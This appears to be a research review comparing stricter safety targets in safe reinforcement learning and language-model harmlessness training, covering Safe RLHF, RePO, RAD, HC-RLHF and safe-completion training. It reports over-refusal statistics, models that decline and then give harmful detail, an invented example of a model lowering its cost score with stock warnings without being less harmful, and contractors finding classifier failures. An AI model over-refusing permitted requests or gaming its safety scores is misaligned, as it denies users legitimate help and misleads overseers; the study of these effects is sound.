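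Full curves of performance against safety also show where a limit matters. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plotted them for eight safety tasks. Performance was highly sensitive to λ, the weight on safety in training, and how restrictive a limit was could vary a lot within one task. The same limit of 25 may therefore fall on a flat part of one task's curve, where extra safety barely reduces performance, and on a steep part of another's.

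On Ant, WCSAC had both a higher return and a lower cost than the baseline, so matching their costs would not remove its advantage if the baseline's return falls as its target gets stricter. But if the baseline's return rises, as the main finding suggests it sometimes does, a strict mean-cost target might do just as well as CVaR.

### What remains when only the strictness changes

The best reply to the sceptic is to vary strictness within one method while keeping the networks, optimizer and tuning the same. The SL-SAC sweep does this, so different baselines can't explain its lower costs at small α.

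In a second case, Kim and colleagues trained SDAC with α at 1 and at 0.25 on four navigation tasks, with five seeds each. At α = 1, which limits the mean cost, the cost ended almost exactly at the limit on three tasks and above it on the fourth, where a small car has to press buttons among moving obstacles. At α = 0.25, SDAC stayed within the limit on all four. It also had the highest return of any method tested on the car task, and its return ranked in the middle or higher on the other three.

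These sweeps support the claim that strictness itself can lower mean cost with little loss of return. They give much less support to the claim that strictness raises return, and the sweep of limits in *HASARD* contradicts it. The sceptical view is therefore strongest against the claim of higher return, which is the most surprising part of the finding.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

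Four changes to an experiment would help distinguish the explanations. For each change, researchers would train with a strict target and with a loose one, then check whether the strict target still does better.

If oscillation causes the advantage of stricter targets, damping the multiplier, for example with PID control, should remove it. The evidence on damping is mixed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* presents PID as a fix for the Lagrangian method's main shortcoming, and in *HASARD* the PID version met its limits consistently and most often beat the other methods. But in the benchmark of Keswani and colleagues, adding PID to SAC-Lagrangian lowered mean cost on six tasks and raised it on four. Adding it to TD3-Lagrangian lowered mean cost on three and raised it on seven. On Safety Gym's Car Goal task, a CVaR limit reduced cost far more than PID did.

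If a stricter target's advantage comes from measurement error, it should shrink as data is added. In the grid experiment with a learned simulator, a fixed margin did become a handicap as data accumulated. If the advantage comes from exploration, it should disappear when both targets learn from the same recorded episodes. The closest evidence on exploration is ORAC's success in the guarded maze.

Matching penalty strength means adjusting λ until the loose method's cost penalty during training equals the strict method's. Comparing the mean-cost variant of OQ-SAC with the full method comes close to this test. Both used the same λ, and the variant's penalty was no heavier for the same predicted costs because a mean is never higher than a CVaR.

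The table gives each explanation's prediction for the strict target's advantage, with the evidence in brackets.

| Explanation | Damp the multiplier | Add data | Fix the data set | Match penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Shrinks (mixed, indirect) | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Disappears (untested) |
| Measurement error | Stays (untested) | Shrinks (indirect support from the grid experiment) | Stays or grows (untested) | Disappears (untested) |
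| Better-aimed corrections from tail targets | Stays (indirect support from Car Goal) | Stays or grows (untested) | Stays (untested) | Stays (evidence against, on HalfCheetah and Hopper) |
| Escape from local optima | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Disappears (untested) |
| Exploration | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Disappears (indirect support from the guarded maze) | Mostly disappears (untested) |
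| Poorly tuned baseline | Disappears if the multiplier was at fault (one seed on Ant) | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Disappears (untested) |
| Different networks or optimizer | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Stays (untested) | Stays (indirect support from the SL-SAC and SDAC ablations) |

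## Stricter harmlessness targets in language model training

Like the robot researchers, developers of language models can require responses to be harmless on average, or they can set a stricter target for every response, for the worst responses, or for the average plus a margin. Researchers have tried all three stricter targets since 2024 and compared them with the same mean-cost baseline. The stricter targets usually produced a larger share of safe responses with little or no loss of helpfulness. Their effect on mean cost was less consistent, and most of the comparisons also changed something besides the target.

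### The mean-cost baseline

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model.

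Unlike the robots' costs, these costs can be negative. The safety labels fix the zero point, because the cost model learns to treat a response with cost C as harmful with probability

1/(1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 implies a 50 per cent probability that people would call the response harmful. The probability is about 95 per cent at a cost of 3, about 5 per cent at −3 and about six in a million at −12. Lowering a response's cost from −12 to −15 hardly changes the risk, but it lowers the mean cost as much as lowering another response's cost from 3 to 0.

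Dai and colleagues originally wanted a cost of at most 0 for every response. They replaced this per-case constraint with a limit on the expected cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for every possible response. PPO then trains the language model on

(reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ)

so that cost has half the weight when λ is 1 and nine tenths when λ is 9. Each update scales λ up or down instead of adding to it, so λ can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

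Training also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. For each response, the penalty is β/2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its original probability. With β at 0.1, doubling a response's probability adds about 0.035 to the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from moving towards strange text that happens to score well.

The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. By the crowdworkers' labels, harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. The mean-cost baseline is therefore fairly strong.

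### Penalizing only the unsafe responses

RePO (rectified policy optimization), developed by Peng and colleagues, restores the per-case constraint with the rectified costs described earlier. It splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains the model on the safe ones using reward alone and on the unsafe ones using the same weighted objective as Safe RLHF. After each batch, λ rises, up to a ceiling, in proportion to the average rectified cost, which counts safe responses as zero.

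The penalty weight λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that it is not a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, but a rectified cost cannot go below its limit of zero.

In the RePO experiment with Alpaca-7B, the multiplier λ ranged from 1 to 15. The untrained model's mean cost on the test prompts was 6.24, so its average rectified cost was at least that high. With a step size of 0.1, λ would climb from 1 to its ceiling in at most 23 updates if the responses did not improve. The experiment also scaled the reward term down by a factor of ten, so at the ceiling the cost term's coefficient is 150 times the reward term's for an unsafe response and zero for a safe one. Under an ordinary mean-cost penalty, a multiplier that never decreases could make a robot safe but useless. RePO reduces that danger by penalizing only responses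 that are still unsafe.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on human preferences, one aim at a time. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model. The safe share is the percentage of responses with a cost of 0 or less. The last column gives the safe share as judged by GPT-4o, a separate language model, mostly on other prompts.

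| Model and method | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe share | Safe share, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
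| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On both models, RePO did better than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, safe share and mean cost, which is the measure that Safe RLHF was trained to limit. (SACPO was more helpful on Llama, but its mean cost was over the limit of 0.)

The Safe RLHF models ended far below their limit, much as SAC-Lagrangian did on Ant. RePO's models were more helpful and also met the mean-cost limit, so Safe RLHF did not have to give up that helpfulness to meet it. If the penalty for drift is ignored, a policy at least 1.7 points better than Safe RLHF's on Alpaca was within the limit.

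RePO's lower mean cost could have come largely from making unsafe responses safe. On Alpaca, its unsafe share was 5.5 percentage points lower than Safe RLHF's. The paper does not give the average cost of the unsafe responses, but if, for illustration, that 5.5% of responses had moved from a cost of 5 to a cost of −14, the mean would have fallen by about 1.05, most of the 1.35 difference.

### What else differed between RePO and its baseline

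Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation because the rectified cost is the main difference between the algorithms, but the published settings differ in several other ways.

| Setting | Safe RLHF, Alpaca | RePO, Alpaca | Safe RLHF, Llama | RePO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (millionths) | 9.65 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Drift coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
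| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor applied to reward | none | 0.1 | none listed | 0.05 |

The Alpaca baseline was a model the Safe RLHF team had already released after its first round. It trained for longer than RePO and with a higher learning rate. Its β was also twice as high, but this may have made little difference because Safe RLHF's formula halves β and RePO's does not.

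On Llama, Peng's team trained both the RePO and Safe RLHF models themselves with the same β, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, so Safe RLHF's mean cost of −6.92 may partly reflect slower learning. The gap in mean cost was also much larger on Llama (5.5 units) than on Alpaca (1.35), where the baseline had the higher learning rate.

The policies were trained and scored with the same reward and cost models, so a policy could score well by exploiting those models' errors. Such errors probably don't explain the whole safety gain, because in the GPT-4o evaluation RePO's share of safe responses was more than 20 percentage points above Safe RLHF's for both language models. The GPT-4o results are weaker evidence on helpfulness, because when comparing two responses GPT-4o was instructed to give one overall score and prioritize harmlessness.

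A separate set of training runs on Alpaca used five random seeds. Near the end, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The difference in safety is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although these runs do not provide final helpfulness scores.

In the Llama experiment, Peng's team kept λ at 1 or above in the Safe RLHF run, so cost always had at least half the weight, even when mean cost was well within the limit. The baseline therefore penalized harm throughout training, but it applied the penalty to safe and unsafe responses alike. If the constraint explains RePO's advantage there, the reason is more likely to be which responses each method penalized than whether it applied a penalty at all.

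### Weighting the worst responses more heavily

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs, or harmfulness scores, with that of its starting model. Its method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), is based on first-order stochastic dominance. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the trained model's responses does not exceed, and let Q₀(q) be the same for the starting model. The trained model's costs are lower in this sense if Q(q) is at most Q₀(q) for every q. For example, its median and 90th-percentile costs must each be no higher than the starting model's.

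Two models often can't be ranked this way, because one is better at some percentiles and worse at others. RAD therefore adds up the improvements and requires a minimum total:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) average 1 and determine how much each percentile counts. Uniform weights are 1 at every percentile, while CVaR weights are 10 for the worst tenth and zero elsewhere. Between these extremes, linear weights are 2q and power weights are 3q². Exponential weights, also in between, rise twentyfold from the safest response to the most harmful.

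The formula counts only improvements, so it does not enforce dominance by itself. If half the percentiles improve by 30 and the other half worsen by 5, the total with uniform weights is 15. That exceeds the researchers' κ of 10, even though half the distribution has become more harmful. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds fully only when no percentile worsens, and they report that the worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training.

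If no percentile gets worse, the uniform version requires the mean cost to fall by at least 10. The starting model's mean was about 0, so the researchers gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10. The CVaR version requires the average cost of the worst tenth to fall by 10, which is not necessarily stricter. If that average started at 15, it would only have to reach 5, and a model could do that with a mean well above −10. The earlier argument that a tail limit implies the same limit on the mean does not apply here.

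The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, with three seeds for each method. In the table, the weight on the worst tenth follows from each formula. The mean-cost column compares each version's reduction with Safe RLHF's, because the paper reports the differences in unnormalized units. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Weight on worst tenth | Safe share | Reduction in mean cost | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
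|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | – | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 10% | 92 ± 5% | 6 ± 8% larger | Similar |
| RAD, Wang | 14% | 96% | 4 ± 4% larger | Similar |
| RAD, linear | 19% | 94 ± 3% | 5 ± 6% smaller | Lower |
| RAD, power | 27% | 96 ± 1% | 3 ± 5% smaller | Similar |
| RAD, exponential | 27% | 96 ± 1% | 6 ± 8% larger | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR | 100% | 97% | 9 ± 2% smaller | Lower |

(Wang weights, which come from insurance pricing, lean gently towards the worst cases. A further version, centred on the 90th percentile alone, had a safe share of 88 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points.)

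Uniform RAD serves as a control for the training algorithm. Safe RLHF trains an extra network to predict future reward and cost, while RAD compares two responses to the same prompt. Uniform RAD still had about the same safe share, mean cost and helpfulness as Safe RLHF, so the change of algorithm seems to have mattered little. The differences among the RAD versions come from the weights.

CVaR weighting raised the safe share from 92 to 97 per cent compared with uniform weighting, but its reduction in mean cost was about 14 per cent smaller. The difference arises because each response receives a bonus that depends on its rank by cost. Under uniform weights, the safest response receives nearly the full bonus, the median response half of it and a response at the 95th percentile a twentieth, so making any response safer increases its bonus. Under CVaR weights, every response outside the worst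 tenth receives the full bonus. Lowering the cost of a median response therefore adds nothing to its bonus, which leaves no incentive to reduce the mean further once the worst cases are under control.

Mild weighting did better overall. Wang, power and exponential weights all reached a safe share of about 96 per cent, with no clear change in mean cost and no loss of helpfulness. Their lead over the uniform version is suggestive at best, because there were only three seeds and the uniform version's results varied by 5 points.

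### The answer depends on which average is measured

The safe share is also an average, with each safe response counted as 1 and each unsafe one as 0. It can improve while mean cost gets worse. Suppose one model gives 93 responses with a cost of −15 and 7 with a cost of 5, while another gives 97 with a cost of −13 and 3 with a cost of 5. The first has the lower mean cost (−13.6 against −12.5) but more than twice as many unsafe responses, so someone who cares about how often the model causes harm would choose the second.

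The CVaR weighting results therefore support the idea that a tail-focused target helps on a looser average measure if that measure is the share of safe responses, but contradict it if the measure is mean cost. RePO improved both measures. The two differ less in robotics, because a harmless episode has a cost of zero, which is the minimum.

The safe share depends on where the cost model's zero lies. The RAD paper describes a cost model trained only on pairwise rankings. The loss for this training depends only on the difference between two responses' costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged, and the rankings do not fix the zero point. If RAD's cost model had no safety labels to anchor it, the line between safe and unsafe is partly arbitrary.

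Chittepu and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, an outside language model, judged which of two responses was less harmful. The percentages below come from comparisons with Safe RLHF.

| RAD version | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 ± 15.0 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| Wang | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 7.4 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
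| Linear | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 12.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| Power | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 ± 7.0 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |
| CVaR | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 ± 2.1 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |

The uniform version performed about as well as Safe RLHF, as it did on the ordinary test prompts. Power weighting had the clearest lead, at almost 10 points with little variation between seeds, followed by exponential weighting. CVaR's lead of under 4 points is well within the variation between seeds. Giving some extra weight to the worst cases seems to help on unfamiliar prompts, but ignoring the other nine tenths of responses does not seem to help more.

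### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report large safety gains without a stricter target. They keep the limit d on mean cost but replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty:

mean reward − λ · max(0, mean cost − d)

This resembles RePO's penalty, but RePO rectifies each cost before averaging. This method averages first, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues chose this order deliberately, arguing that a limit on every response would make training brittle.

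Their cost model leaves less room for very safe responses to offset unsafe ones. It is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, and it outputs a cost between 0 and 1, with 0.5 dividing safe from unsafe. At a limit of 0.5, a perfectly safe response can offset only one response with the maximum cost of 1. On Safe RLHF's scale, with a limit of 0, a response with a cost of −15 can offset three with a cost of 5.

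An ablation separates the effects of the new penalty and the new cost model. The researchers trained a policy with each combination, and human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
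| New classifier | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone added 6 points to the safe share, and the new cost model alone added 11. Together they added almost 30, which is 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The penalty may work better when the costs are more accurate, but the paper does not report repeated runs or the number of prompts in this test. Still, changing how the cost model measures harm affected the results more than most changes to the constraint have, which is a reason for caution about the rest of this literature.

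The old cost model was badly miscalibrated on the researchers' test prompts, many of which contain alarming words in harmless contexts. It classed only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. A limit on its scores is therefore stricter than it looks, because a response must be far safer than people require to count as safe. This unintended strictness did not produce a safe policy, presumably because much of the training penalized responses that were already harmless.

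In theory, a large enough λ keeps the excess over the limit arbitrarily small. The theorem requires λ to be at least the maximum reward divided by the tolerated excess. If rewards go up to 10 and the tolerance is 0.1, λ must be at least 100, or 200 if rewards can also be as low as −10. The researchers used a moderate value chosen by experiment. When they fixed λ at 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, remained in the unsafe region. Across these settings, safer responses were less helpful, as elementary theory predicts.

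Human judges also compared the full method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found the full method more harmless on 677 and less harmless on 455, and more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. The ablation suggests that much of this advantage depends on the cost model.

### A margin below the limit

The method closest to training at a lower mean-cost target is HC-RLHF (high-confidence RLHF), which uses the Seldonian split between choosing a candidate and testing it. While choosing the candidate, Chittepu and colleagues require

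mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit that the finished model has to meet. K has one part for the small batches used in training and another for the later safety test:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts and t is about 1.3 for the allowed failure rate of 10 per cent. With a batch of 100 and the 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.56. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a limit of 0 becomes a training target of about −5.6. Nearly all of that margin comes from the batch term, so adding test prompts would hardly reduce it.

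Because of the margin, a model can meet the training target either by lowering its mean cost or by making its costs less variable. If costs were normally distributed, a K of 0.56 would in effect limit the average cost of the worst two thirds of responses. HC-RLHF's target is therefore lower and also puts slightly more weight on high-cost responses.

On 100 prompts for each measure, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

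| Model | Helpfulness: wins / ties / losses | Harmlessness: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

The evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. If the methods were equally good, a helpfulness gap as large as 55 to 30 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and a harmlessness gap as large as 46 to 29 about 6 per cent of the time. This is surprising, because a stricter safety target would not obviously make a model more helpful. HC-RLHF also replaces PPO with the simpler training algorithm used in RAD, which may explain some of the gain. The near tie between uniform RAD and Safe RLHF is evidence against this explanation, but it comes from a different experiment with a different limit.

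In 30 trials on a smaller Qwen model, each with 1,000 training prompts and a limit of 0, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 4 per cent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the margin may have been larger than necessary.

### Changing only the threshold

Two of these five papers vary the threshold in some way, but none trains models that differ only in the threshold and reports their mean cost and helpfulness.

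Dai and colleagues tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after their first round, and their models became safer and more helpful over the following rounds. However, they also collected new prompts by attacking the model, changed the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and retrained the reward and cost models each round. Because the cost model changed, a limit of −3 meant something slightly different from one round to the next.

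Chittepu and colleagues came closer with HC-RLHF. They trained Llama3.2-3B with both methods at five limits and checked whether each model's mean cost on new prompts met the limit used in its training.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Safe RLHF met the loose limits but missed the strict ones, while HC-RLHF, which trains with a margin, met them all. This fits the idea that a margin makes up for error in training, although each result comes from a single run and the two training algorithms differ. The paper reports only whether each model passed, not its mean cost or helpfulness. A model that missed a limit of −12 might still have had a lower mean cost than one that met a limit of −7.

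A slightly lower threshold might also have little effect. Safe RLHF's Alpaca model trained with a limit of 0 and reached a mean cost of −12.50, which would also have met a limit of −3 or even −10. Lowering the limit to −3 would have changed how λ evolved during training, but it would not have ruled out the same final model. A useful experiment would need limits above and below the cost that the baseline reaches, such as 0, −5, −10 and −15, along with several seeds and a judge not used in training.

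## What strict harmlessness training costs, and which explanations carry over

A language model can almost always improve its harmlessness score by refusing to answer, even if a stricter target makes it refuse requests it could have answered safely. An average helpfulness score can also hide this over-refusal. Suppose a model starts refusing 10 per cent of prompts, and its helpfulness score falls by 5 points on each of those but rises by 1 point on each of the others. Its average score rises by 0.4 points despite the added refusals.

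### Measuring over-refusal

The usual tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similarly structured unsafe ones. A pair might ask how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that resemble unsafe instructions. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety record but an over-refusal rate of 100 per cent.

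*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on these two benchmarks and two others. The table shows the OR-Bench results for five of the models. Harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
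| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Llama was safe but often over-refused, while Qwen was slightly safer and rarely over-refused. Airavata did badly on both measures. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, but with so few models the true correlation could be as strong as 0.4 in either direction. The models also come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to a single model when its safety target gets stricter.

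Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports each model's results with and without the instructions that Anthropic's consumer website adds to every conversation, which include safety instructions. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with.

| Model | Harmless rate, without → with | Over-refusal, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
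| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

All four models became safer and refused more. For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevented 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 3 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. But harmless requests are far more common. If fewer than about one in 15 requests on sensitive topics is harmful, the needless refusals outnumber the harmful responses prevented. The instructions may still be worthwhile, since a harmful response can do much more damage than a refusal.

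Training can have the same effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier methods of safety training, R2D and SafeChain. R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection. The paper's own method balanced the two goals better, though some over-refusal remained. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

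*RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 leading models on biology prompts and supplements the refusal rate with Youden's J, which measures how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. In its simplest form, J is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

A refusal can also contain harmful content. Without the added instructions, Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless rate than its predecessors, mainly because of its responses to questions about illegal drugs. It would decline the explicit request and then give related practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded these responses strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Dai and colleagues saw a cruder version of this behavior in their first Safe RLHF model. When asked about the ideal murder weapon,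 it declined to answer, then explained which weapons would suit which situation.

### Judging the response instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to make models safe with fewer refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem using two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound at a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

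Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer route to the user's goal. Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The overview wins.

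Under a penalty of λ times cost, a refusal could beat the overview by having a lower cost, even if both were safe. Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives no extra credit once a response fully complies with the policy. But it doesn't enforce a hard safety limit, so a borderline answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get 0.63, slightly more than the safe overview.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models with otherwise the same design, data and amount of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four responses to each. Safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than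 one point on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons risk, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and general safety advice 2. Ratings from human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy are better evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 per cent.

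These results don't show that a stricter target helps, because OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour to allow high-level information that it would previously have withheld. They do suggest that much of the over-refusal came from judging the request, and that a developer can remove it without making the model less safe. Later work has built on this idea. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change whether the model refuses, but steers the wording of its response towards explanations and alternatives.

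### Errors in the cost model

A simulator counts a robot's safety violations exactly, but a language model's violations are estimated by a cost model that predicts human judgement. The cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6 per cent accuracy, but it correctly picked the more harmful of two responses only 74.5 per cent of the time. Classification accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in later rounds, after the researchers added prompts designed to attack the language model.

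The gap between the two kinds of accuracy matters for strict targets because bringing mean cost from −3 to −10 relies heavily on differences among responses that are already safe. The cost model can only distinguish these responses by ranking them, which is the less accurate of its two functions. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, since Dai and colleagues did not measure accuracy at different cost levels.

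A model's harm score can keep falling after its responses stop becoming less harmful. In an invented example, a model gives 60 harmless responses that each score −4 and 40 harmful ones that each score 6. Training first makes 30 of the harmful responses harmless, which lowers their scores to −4. The model then learns to add a stock warning, which lowers any response's score by 4 but doesn't make human judges find it less harmful.

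| Stage | Mean cost | Unsafe by the cost model | Harmful by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 responses rewritten | −3 | 10% | 10% |
| One warning in every response | −7 | 10% | 10% |
| Two warnings in every response | −11 | 0% | 10% |

With a target of −3, training would stop at the second row, where the cost model is still accurate. A target of −10 pushes the model to the last row, where the score no longer reflects any of the remaining harm. Penalizing only unsafe responses, as RePO does, would leave the 90 harmless responses free of warnings, but the other 10 could still pass by adding two warnings each, and only a judge outside the training process would detect that they are still harmful.

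Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat similar result in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Its simplest version samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward − λ · cost. For a small Llama model, they calculated that λ = 0.6 would just meet the cost limit. Separately trained reward and cost models rated the responses very harmful at λ = 0 and much less harmful at 0.6; at λ = 2, they rated them less helpful but only slightly safer. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the same responses barely changed across the three settings.

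They attribute the discrepancy to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may have been rating overall quality. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned scores. This explanation is plausible, but the same judge did rate responses as more harmless at higher λ when LARA guided the model word by word instead of choosing among finished responses. The judge could therefore detect at least some differences in harmlessness, and the learned scores may have exaggerated the improvement. Human ratings would be needed to determine whether the judge or the learned scores were more accurate.

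### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the non-profit Redwood Research tested how much a very conservative threshold for rejecting text would reduce its quality. They had a language model add a sentence to a short story excerpt without introducing a physical injury. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system rejected any sentence that scored above the threshold and tried another. The researchers also made the classifier more cautious by training it to treat every example that people had labelled "Unsure" as an injury.

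With the final threshold, the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, people preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary test data, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

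The researchers had chosen the lowest threshold that kept quality close to 50 per cent, so the loss was small partly because of how they chose it. They learned that a threshold this strict could meet that condition, probably because a story can continue in many ways. The system rejected 50 to 60 per cent of the sentences it proposed, but it needed only two or three attempts on average to find an acceptable one.

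The threshold did not make the classifier reliable against deliberate attack. Even after the classifier was trained on adversarial examples, contractors using a software tool needed only 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13.

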